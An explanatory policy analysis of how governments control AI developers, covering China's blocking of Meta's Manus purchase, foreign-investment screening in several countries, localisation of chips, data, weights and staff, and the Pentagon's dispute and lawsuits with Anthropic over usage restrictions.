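China's security review of foreign investment has up to three stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, about five months in all, and officials can extend the last one. They can approve the purchase, block it, or approve it on conditions that remove the security risk. A condition might keep the investor's staff away from source code, or leave a sensitive unit out of the sale. If the buyer has already completed the purchase, officials can make it sell the shares or assets and return the company to how it was before. According to an analysis published by the legal directory Chambers and Partners, Chinese law allows no appeal against the decision.

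### How Manus came within China's reach

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, developed the early version. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the company in early 2025. A Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., appeared around 2023 and became the app's listed developer.

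Manus launched in March 2025. Within about two months it had raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, and a Benchmark partner had joined its board. In mid-2025, the company moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore.

On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus. Meta did not disclose the price, but Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, put it at more than $2 billion. According to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. The companies did not wait for Chinese approval; Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) dates the acquisition to the day of the announcement.

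On 8 January the Chinese commerce ministry said it would examine the purchase of Manus under the rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and acquisitions. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China. On 27 April the security review office, without giving reasons, prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and ordered the parties to unwind it.

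Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, but the Chambers analysis suggests how Chinese law could still apply. China's foreign investment law covers investment made "directly or indirectly" in the country. By reviewing a "project" rather than one company's shares, officials could treat the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one business's history, and Meta's purchase as indirect investment in that business. Zhou also concludes that moving the parent company offshore does not help if the technology, people or data are still closely tied to China. Both lawyers are inferring the reasoning, since officials published none.

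Zhou and the Chambers analysis disagree somewhat about export controls. Zhou thinks the transfer of Manus's technology was probably one of Beijing's main concerns. The Chambers analysis is more cautious, because the nearest entry in China's catalogue of restricted technologies covers speech and AI interaction software only if it was designed for Chinese or minority languages. Manus's main technical strength, coordinating several models to finish a task, does not obviously fit that entry. The security review is the only legal ground that China is known to have used, and founders cannot tell from it how many Chinese connections are too many.

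The sellers had strong reasons to cooperate with China because it had power over Chinese investors such as Tencent and over any founder in the country, though it had no direct power over Meta's headquarters.

### What the order could undo

Investors had already received their money when Beijing ordered Meta to unwind its acquisition of Manus, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear how Meta could do so. Beijing set a preliminary deadline of several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*, but the separation took about four months.

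At the start of June Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal work. The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, which relies on unnamed sources and a company memo, adds that Meta told employees to move existing Manus projects onto Meta's systems. Early investors including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, which Meta had bought out only months earlier, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

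In August Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since 29 December. They could back it up first and restore it afterwards. Global Times reported that the company resumed independent operation on 1 September with its founders in charge. In October its parent raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and several earlier backers, according to The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* (2026).

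An order can move shares to new owners, close accounts and force the deletion of known files, but Meta's engineers will still remember what they learned about Manus in the five months before June. Copied code is also hard to detect, because copying leaves the original in place and only someone with wide access to Meta's systems could search for a copy. The problem would be worse with a frontier developer, because a foreign buyer that owned one for five months could copy its best model onto a single drive and keep it after returning the shares.

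The separation did not bring Manus back to China either. In August the company said it stored its data in the United States and Singapore. The Business Times reported in June that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which is not the same as moving back.

Reviewing a deal before it closes avoids most of these difficulties. The Chambers analysis advises buyers to make key approvals a condition of closing, which would have delayed Meta's deal slightly but avoided the separation. Beijing may care more about deterrence, and The Straits Times describes Manus as a cautionary tale for Chinese entrepreneurs. However, some founders may decide to leave China before writing any code, which would harm China more than a late sale.

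### China's wider controls on capital

A State Council regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. It may let officials intervene earlier in a case like Manus, when the founders first move money or technology abroad.

The law firm Pillsbury reports that the regulation ties approval of outbound investment to the rules on technology exports and data, and that officials can impose fines, force sales and restrict future investments. Haynes Boone, another law firm, reads it as covering individual residents of China for the first time, along with later sales of overseas assets and major technology licences. A second analysis published by Chambers and Partners says Article 13 also forbids companies to transfer restricted technology or data by sending technical staff abroad. Technology can move through licences and staff transfers without any change of owner, so this regulation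 goes further than an ordinary ownership rule.

The regulation's practical effect is still hard to judge. Article 15 sets up a security review of outbound investments but leaves the scope, procedure and thresholds to later rules (Mayer Brown, 2026). Mayer Brown also warns that even a founder's temporary presence in China may bring a deal under the regulation.

Beijing may also be restricting incoming American investment. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *大陸發改委禁止外資收購Manus 要求撤銷交易* relays a Bloomberg report that regulators told some technology companies to refuse US investment unless they had explicit approval. A spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission denied this. "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment," he said, as quoted in Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. Both accounts could be true if regulators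 told only a few sensitive companies to ask first, rather than telling the whole industry to refuse foreign money.

In November the office that had blocked the Manus deal also barred the Japanese group SoftBank from buying ABB's robotics business in China. That business was part of a $5.375 billion purchase of ABB's robotics division worldwide, and EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026) reports that the companies have not said what will happen to the rest of the purchase. The decision suggests that buyers from outside the United States also risk being blocked. It adds no evidence about how far the office's authority extends offshore, because this business had an obvious connection to China.

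### Screening in the United States, Britain and the EU

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Its regulations define control as power over important decisions and set no minimum ownership percentage. Zhou notes that a 2018 law extended its reach to smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review such an investment if it gives the investor a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in how the company uses its technology or data. A frontier developer could well be one of these companies, because of export-controlled technology or the data it holds on its users.

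Most CFIUS filings are voluntary, but a buyer who doesn't file risks being ordered to sell years later. ByteDance, the Chinese-controlled owner of TikTok, bought the American app Musical.ly in 2017 and built TikTok's US business on it. In August 2020, after a CFIUS review, the US government ordered ByteDance to sell that business's assets and user data. The dispute lasted until January 2026, by which time Congress had passed a special law and the Supreme Court had upheld it. ByteDance now keeps 19.9% of a new American joint venture, just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled, so a case-by-case review ended in something like a fixed cap. The process took far longer than the Manus separation, but TikTok could argue its case in court and the public learned the government's reasons.

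The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since January 2025, bans some American investments in Chinese companies and requires notice of others, depending on what the company makes. Officials do not review each deal, so the rule's nickname, "reverse CFIUS", is misleading. Americans may not invest in a developer of an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Below those limits but above 10²³ operations, they may invest but must notify the Treasury. Separate tests cover uses such as military targeting and mass surveillance. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips would pass the notification threshold in about three and a half hours.

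In December 2025 Congress put controls on outbound investment into statute by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act as part of the annual defence law. The act extends the controls to hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, and to countries such as Russia and Iran. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. Until those take effect, investors must follow the 2025 rule.

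Britain relies more on percentage thresholds for ownership. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone buying into a company in a listed sensitive sector needs approval before their shares or votes exceed 25%, exceed 50%, or reach 75%. The rule applies to British buyers too, and a purchase made without approval is legally void. AI is a listed sector, but as first written the category covered only AI for identifying or tracking people, objects and events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. The developer of a general-purpose model might therefore be covered only because of the model's hacking skills.

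In the European Union, member states decide whether to allow a foreign investment. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revised regulation that would require every member state to screen foreign investment in a common list of fields, including AI. An 18-month transition period begins when the regulation enters into force, so governments still decide individual deals under national law in 2026.

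### A fund buys 9%, 26% and 51%

Suppose a private foreign fund raises its stake in a frontier developer to 9%, then 26%, then 51%. The table shows what would happen if the developer were Chinese, American or British, assuming that its work falls into each country's sensitive category.

| Fund's total stake | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | No filing, unless votes or side agreements bring material influence | CFIUS can review it if the fund gets a board seat, technical information or a say over the technology | No duty to notify; ministers can call the deal in if it brings material influence |
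| 26% | Fund must file if it gains material influence | CFIUS can probably review it; filing is usually voluntary | Fund needs approval before completing |
| 51% | Fund must file before completing | CFIUS can review it as foreign control; filing is usually voluntary | Fund needs a new approval before completing |

A 9% shareholder would usually be outvoted, but investors in start-ups often negotiate more influence than their votes would give them. Manus, for example, gave a Benchmark partner a board seat in a funding round that sold at most about 15% of the company, based on a reported valuation of roughly $500 million. A 26% stake in a British company is enough to block changes to its constitution, which need 75% of the votes. Chinese company law requires only two-thirds, so an investor would need more than a third to block them. With 51% of the votes, an investor could normally choose an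 AI developer's directors and, through them, decide what it trains and who gets the weights.

Under American rules, a foreign fund could buy a majority of a frontier developer without notifying CFIUS, but this would be risky because the committee could later demand a sale. Filing is compulsory if the developer's technology would need an export licence to reach the fund, or if a foreign government owns at least 49% of the fund and the fund takes 25% or more of the developer.

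### Access without ownership

Ownership limits are easier to enforce than most rules on AI because a large purchase involves sellers, banks, lawyers and a share register. Shell companies can hide the final owner, but they rarely hide the whole deal. Screening foreign investors is most useful for safety when it keeps an untrustworthy investor off the board of a company with unpublished model weights, because a director can request confidential information without having to steal it.

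Screening does much less to reduce the number of developers. Blocking a takeover leaves two independent developers where there might have been one. Cutting off foreign capital could put a developer out of business, but only if domestic investors don't replace the money. Manus raised its $500 million within six weeks of regaining its independence, largely from investors with roots in China. However, Manus builds AI agents, and the much larger sums needed to train frontier models may be harder to replace.

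A foreign rival can also get much of what it wants without buying a share, for instance by renting compute. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, the $75 million that Manus raised in 2025 would pay for about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the level at which the American outbound rule forbids investment. The rule limits who may finance a Chinese developer, but does not stop the developer from renting chips with money from elsewhere.

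Companies can also gain expertise by hiring people instead of buying their employer. Much of what Meta bought was a team, and a competitor could have gained the same skills by hiring the engineers away, without triggering an investment review. China can restrict such moves through Article 13 and its reported travel advice to executives. Western governments have fewer ways to restrict them and have good reasons not to seek more.

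A company can also license technology for a fee. China's new regulation may cover large licences. The American outbound rule covers investments, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary licence that involves no shares, though export controls still may.

The largest gap in these limits is that they do not cover published weights. An American investor cannot buy shares in a Chinese laboratory that is training a model above the US Treasury's threshold, but can download the model and build a business on it if the laboratory publishes the weights.

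## Requirements to keep chips, computing, data and people at home

Localisation requirements make developers use chips, computing, data, weights or staff that are located in the country or come from it. They address a gap in ownership limits, because a developer can still train its models on rented chips in another country, or send its best engineers there, after a government has blocked a foreign shareholder.

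Some governments want these rules for security of supply, since a country that makes its own chips can keep training models after a foreign supplier cuts it off. Others want jurisdiction over systems that might be dangerous, because officials can enter a data centre, question its staff or shut off its power only on their own territory. The two aims often call for different rules. Requiring domestic chips can protect supply but does not extend jurisdiction, because Chinese officials can inspect a data centre in China whether its chips come from Huawei or Nvidia.

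### Chinese chips for Chinese data centres

China has gone furthest in requiring domestic chips, but it has published few of its requirements. In August 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*, officials told data-centre operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese makers. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reports that within three months officials had issued guidance allowing only Chinese AI chips in new data centres with any state funding. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

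The funding condition does not apply to companies that build entirely with their own money, but it could still cover much of the industry. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, and Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI projects since 2021. Reuters's two unnamed sources did not know whether the guidance applied in every province and did not say which agency had issued it. One private company in the north-west, which had planned to install Nvidia chips, suspended its project before construction began. Enforcement should be fairly easy, since officials who help fund a data centre can ask for its purchase records, count the chips and withhold the next payment.

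A second unpublished rule covers the factories that make the chips. Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) says a company seeking state approval to build or expand a plant must show, through its procurement tenders, that at least half the equipment will be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short. They relax the rule for advanced production lines, where China does not yet make everything a factory needs, so the rule is weakest for plants that make AI chips.

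The equipment rule seems to be helping Chinese suppliers. Naura, the largest of them, is testing its etching tools on an advanced production line at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and one person told Reuters that the rule had sped this up. The rule is not the only cause, however. A former Naura employee said the change began with the American export restrictions of 2023, which left Chinese factories with little choice but to try local equipment.

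### Beijing's changing policy on the H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, an older chip that is still very useful for training. Beijing then restricted the purchases itself. Chinese officials first told companies to stop buying while they considered a quota that would make H200 buyers also buy a set share of Chinese chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). The Business Times' *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted* reports that in mid-January officials told customs agents not to let the chips in and told companies not to buy them unless "necessary". They did not define "necessary", which left them free to relax the policy later without announcing a change.

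By July the shortage of training capacity had become serious enough for Beijing to allow some chip imports. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Beijing wanted to ease the bottleneck temporarily while still pursuing self-sufficiency. The first Nvidia H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licences that officials granted case by case. The United States allowed each company perhaps 100,000 chips, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says most of them had to stay outside the mainland. They were to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough power to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

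In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting China's approval to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. At the January price of roughly $27,000 a chip, the stockpile would be worth about $16 billion. It could fill thirty clusters of 20,000 chips. Because the H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100, each cluster could train a model past the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about two weeks.

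Beijing has never explained this policy. The most obvious motive is to protect Chinese chipmakers, but analysts quoted in Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* thought Beijing might also want leverage before Trump's visit in the spring. Graylin and Rosenwasser go too far in taking the policy as the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out race to artificial general intelligence. They argue that a country in such a race would not refuse the better chip, but a government in a hurry can still worry about depending on its rival, and Chinese companies could meanwhile rent even better Nvidia chips abroad. The two were also writing on 1 July, about a week before news of the easing.

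Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's products, and although customs officers can stop chips at a port, some get through. Dealers on the mainland were offering servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China have, for more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) each. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Data from the research firm IDC, reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, put it at 34% in the first half of 2026, against 28% for Huawei. IDC did not say which chips it had counted or whether they included smuggled ones, so the two estimates of Nvidia's share may differ partly because they cover different chips.

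### What domestic chips cost developers

The price of restricted chips is one measure of the cost. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. At the January price, eight of the chips alone would cost $216,000. The rest of the server accounts for some of the difference, but most of it is probably due to scarcity, which both governments have caused.

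Chinese chips have been harder to train on. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, which officials had encouraged to use Huawei's chips, could not complete a training run on them even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model). The Decoder still described this division in January 2026, but that month Z.ai released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. An image generator is much smaller than a frontier language model, so this showed that training on Huawei's chips was possible, but not that they could match Nvidia's at the largest scale.

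Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 chips and can rival Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system on some measures, an analyst says in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The Huawei system costs about $8 million, more than smaller developers can afford, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it needs nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's. Power use matters less in China than it would in Europe because China has plenty of cheap electricity. The number of chips required is a bigger problem, because chips are scarce. The chipmaker SMIC is working at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

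Until November 2026, developers could avoid much of this cost by renting Nvidia chips abroad, mostly in South-East Asia. Overseas data centres supplied about 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese companies. Then the US Commerce Department barred data centres outside the United States from selling significant computing power to Chinese customers without a licence. Z.ai soon fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and is considering moving up to half of that budget to Chinese suppliers if they can deliver enough chips.

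Washington caused these delays, but they are also the best available evidence of how much full localisation would set back a Chinese developer today. Moonshot expects to release fewer than half as many major models. However, the company has an interest in getting its overseas computing back, and its estimate may prove too pessimistic if Chinese factories expand quickly.

### Where data, clusters and weights must stay

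The oldest localisation rules concern data. Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and other important data in the country and to undergo a security assessment before sending it abroad. Such a rule protects the people whose records are stored, but a developer can obey it and still train a dangerous model elsewhere, since most training data comes from public web pages, books and code that anyone can copy. Data is also easy to move. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, to train a model on rented Nvidia chips there.

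European governments have found that storing data at home may not keep it out of foreign hands. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, a US court can order an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the server is. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate committee that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French citizens' data. The European Commission has therefore started to consider who runs a cloud service as well as where it is. In its October 2025 tender for cloud services, worth up to €180 million, it scores bidders on criteria that include their exposure to foreign law and the origin of their equipment. That year it also announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Both measures are mainly meant to reduce dependence on American companies. More data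 centres in Europe would give European inspectors more sites to inspect, but they would need a separate law to give them the right to enter and ask what a cluster was training.

A rule on where large computing clusters must be located gives a government much more control over training, because inspectors know where to go and have weeks or months to act. China already steers much of its data-centre construction towards western provinces with cheap power. In the United States, the Biden administration issued a location rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule offered the largest American cloud companies general permission to export chips if they kept at least half of their AI computing in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. The companies' own records would have shown whether they complied, and those that did not could have lost the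 permission. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying.

Its replacement was a series of separate deals, and those with Gulf states show that one country can host chips while another keeps some control over them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. By a rough calculation, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, in about five weeks. The Emirates had also promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was getting. The Emirati government can send officials into a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The US government cannot, but it can refuse to supply the next generation of chips, and American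 companies that run data centres there can turn away a customer. Each government can therefore stop a training run if it learns of it in time, which is safer than if only one could. The arrangement becomes weaker if the host seizes the chips or finds another supplier.

Model weights are much harder to keep in one place than the cluster that produced them. A rule could require them to stay in the country or on the servers of approved operators. The withdrawn American rule would have required a licence to send the unpublished weights of the largest models to most countries. An operator can slow copying by limiting how fast data leaves the building. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit a second, but more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives security staff time to notice. This limit doesn't prevent an employee from taking the weights out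 on a hard drive or a developer from choosing to publish them.

### Approval to leave China

Restrictions on people are more intrusive. China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, some academics and senior managers of state companies. In 2025 it advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. By May 2026 some of the most important staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials keep a list of people chosen for their importance to the country, which can include young researchers and leave out older managers. The number of people on the list is not publicly known.

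The exit rules that took effect on 15 September are a separate measure, although news reports often treat the two as one. The rules let officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken the law on technology exports or imports in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. People who harmed national security while abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) adds that officials need not tell people about a ban if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Some people may therefore learn of a ban only at the airport.

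Lawyers differ on how much the exit regulation changes. 宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, stress that it creates no general requirement for approval to leave. The immigration authority also says that ordinary travel is unaffected. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control centre, interprets one article more broadly in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), as a clear legal basis for stopping anyone whose departure might endanger national security, whether or not they have broken a specific export rule. If CISTEC is right, officials now have firmer legal ground for exit bans like the one they reportedly placed on Manus executives in March.

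At the end of September, Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement had begun to cover families. The Standard says spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, notes that this is not a blanket ban and may not apply to the relatives of everyone on the list. The requirement is presumably meant to bring staff back from trips abroad, since an engineer whose children are in Beijing is likely to return from a conference in California. It also restricts people who may have nothing to do with AI because of what a relative knows.

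Border officers can enforce these rules at little expense because they already check every passport. The rules do harm developers, but the harm is hard to measure, and no one has published figures on recruitment since the controls began. Ambitious engineers may go abroad before they are important enough to be listed, and Chinese researchers already overseas may hesitate to return. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that China had been good at bringing talent home but that "it now seems these might be one way journeys."

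Keeping researchers at home benefits the state mostly by delaying the spread of unpublished methods. A researcher who stays in Hangzhou can still talk to foreigners online, and DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their methods and weights. Officials could also question researchers who stay about a dangerous system, but those researchers would find it harder to meet foreign colleagues and discuss how to make such systems safe.

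The United States would hurt its own companies if it copied even a mild version of this policy. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. Barring non-citizens from working on frontier models would exclude many of the people who build them, and some would go to work for a rival.

### Which rules serve which aim

The same policy can appeal both to officials who worry about foreign suppliers and to those who worry about dangerous models, so it is easy to overestimate how much it addresses either concern.

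| Rule | Security of supply | Jurisdiction over a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| State-funded data centres must use domestic chips | Good in the long run, but shortages come first | Little, since inspectors can enter the building anyway |
| Half of a chip factory's equipment must be domestic | Good, if the equipment works well enough | None directly |
| Large clusters must stand in the country | Limited if the chips and spare parts are foreign | Good, if inspectors have a right of entry |
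| Personal data must stay in the country | Little | Very little |
| Weights must stay in the country | Protects access to a model already trained | Some, until somebody copies or publishes them |
| Key staff need approval to travel | Keeps some expertise at home | Some, because officials can question the staff |

China's experience suggests that the two aims can conflict. When Beijing kept H200s out of the mainland, it gave companies another reason to train in Malaysia, where Chinese inspectors have no right to enter a data centre. American export controls, which began in 2022, were the main reason for that move. Still, a government that cared most about seeing what its developers were training would have let the stockpile in from Hong Kong and put it in registered data centres. Beijing can still give orders to a Chinese company that trains abroad, but it has to rely more on what the company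 chooses to report.

### Do national clusters add builders?

The main safety objection to localisation is that more countries will be able to build dangerous systems if every government insists on its own chips and cluster. The usual reply is that a government will then be answerable for each cluster.

Whether a new cluster adds a builder depends on who was using the chips before. If one country hosts 300,000 chips, and developers from that country and two others each rent a third, moving the two foreign shares home leaves the number of builders at three, but the host can no longer cut off the other two. If one developer had been using all 300,000, dividing them among the three countries creates two new builders, if the other countries have the researchers to use them, and leaves each builder with a third of the original computing power. At the slowest rate of progress Barnett reports, better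 training methods would make up the difference in about a year.

China's chip shortage has so far favoured large companies with their own data centres. An analyst at Maybank told The Straits Times that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu invested early in theirs, while Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from these rivals. Relying on scarce domestic chips could therefore leave China with fewer frontier developers for a few years. The danger comes later, if Chinese factories learn to make enough good chips to supply other countries as well as China.

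The reply is right that localisation makes it clearer which government is answerable for a training run. When a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia, three governments have a partial claim to supervise the run, and each can assume that another is doing so. If the run takes place on a national cluster, one government is clearly responsible. But that government may have no law that lets it inspect training runs (the United States has none today), or it may ignore warnings out of pride in its national laboratory. Other countries would then know which government to blame after a disaster, but that is much less useful than being able to prevent it.

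Making governments answerable does not require domestic chips. A state could require the operator of every large cluster on its territory to register it, report its biggest training runs and admit inspectors, regardless of who made or rents the chips. This would burden developers far less than a ban on Nvidia chips. It would miss training runs abroad unless the state also required its own companies to report them, and it would work only if the host government wanted the information.

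## Procurement, compulsion and state shareholdings

A government can influence what an AI developer builds and whom it serves by buying from it, ordering it to serve the state ahead of others, or taking shares in it. Keeping a data centre in the country lets officials inspect it but does not give them this influence. The Trump administration has bought AI models for the military, threatened to compel a developer that attached conditions to its models, and become the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel.

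### Terms of purchase

A government that buys access to an AI model has to agree with the supplier on what it may use the model for, whether the supplier can cut off access, and who may change the model. Suppliers usually limit use through a usage policy, which lists things the customer promises not to do. A supplier can watch for violations and block them when it runs the model on its own servers, but it has to rely on the customer's promise once a copy is running on a classified military network.

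The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This covers what a supplier is able to do as well as what it has promised. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can always switch it off, so agencies that read the memorandum literally will want copies on computers they control.

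Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly violated the policy, including subcontractors. They can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the policy into contract requirements. The national security memorandum also directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers quickly, so that losing one supplier would matter less.

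The memorandum leaves permitted uses mostly to existing law. Agencies may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but the memorandum does not settle what counts as unlawful when a model can do things that legislators never considered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* makes a similar criticism. The privacy group EPIC dismisses the passages on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

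Under the policy, a developer that discovered a model already in military use was behaving dangerously could warn the Pentagon but would need permission to withdraw the model. The shutdown duty in Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would conflict with the memorandum unless Congress exempted military copies.

### Anthropic's two red lines

The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over permitted uses. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides did not contest most of its facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company got a top-secret clearance after an 18-month vetting process, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy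 for military customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a wider deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

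The Pentagon reasonably worried about having to ask a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's executives had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. A fixed ban would at least be more predictable than approval by telephone, because commanders could plan around it.

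Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from and the second that the Pentagon could not do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

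On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove the company's products. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and told him they were "very close".

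If the government had only taken its business elsewhere, as a customer ordinarily would, Anthropic would have lost up to $200 million. Hegseth's order also threatened Anthropic's business with other customers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and no one contradicted it.

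### Two lawsuits with different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin reviewed the designation made under a defence procurement law, which covers the risk of "an adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system. She suspended the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

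By then the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door during an operation. The evidence showed that the company cannot see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to supply sound models in future, partly because of what the company had told the press. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had no power to make contractors boycott it. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

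The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but did not think a bad motive was necessary.

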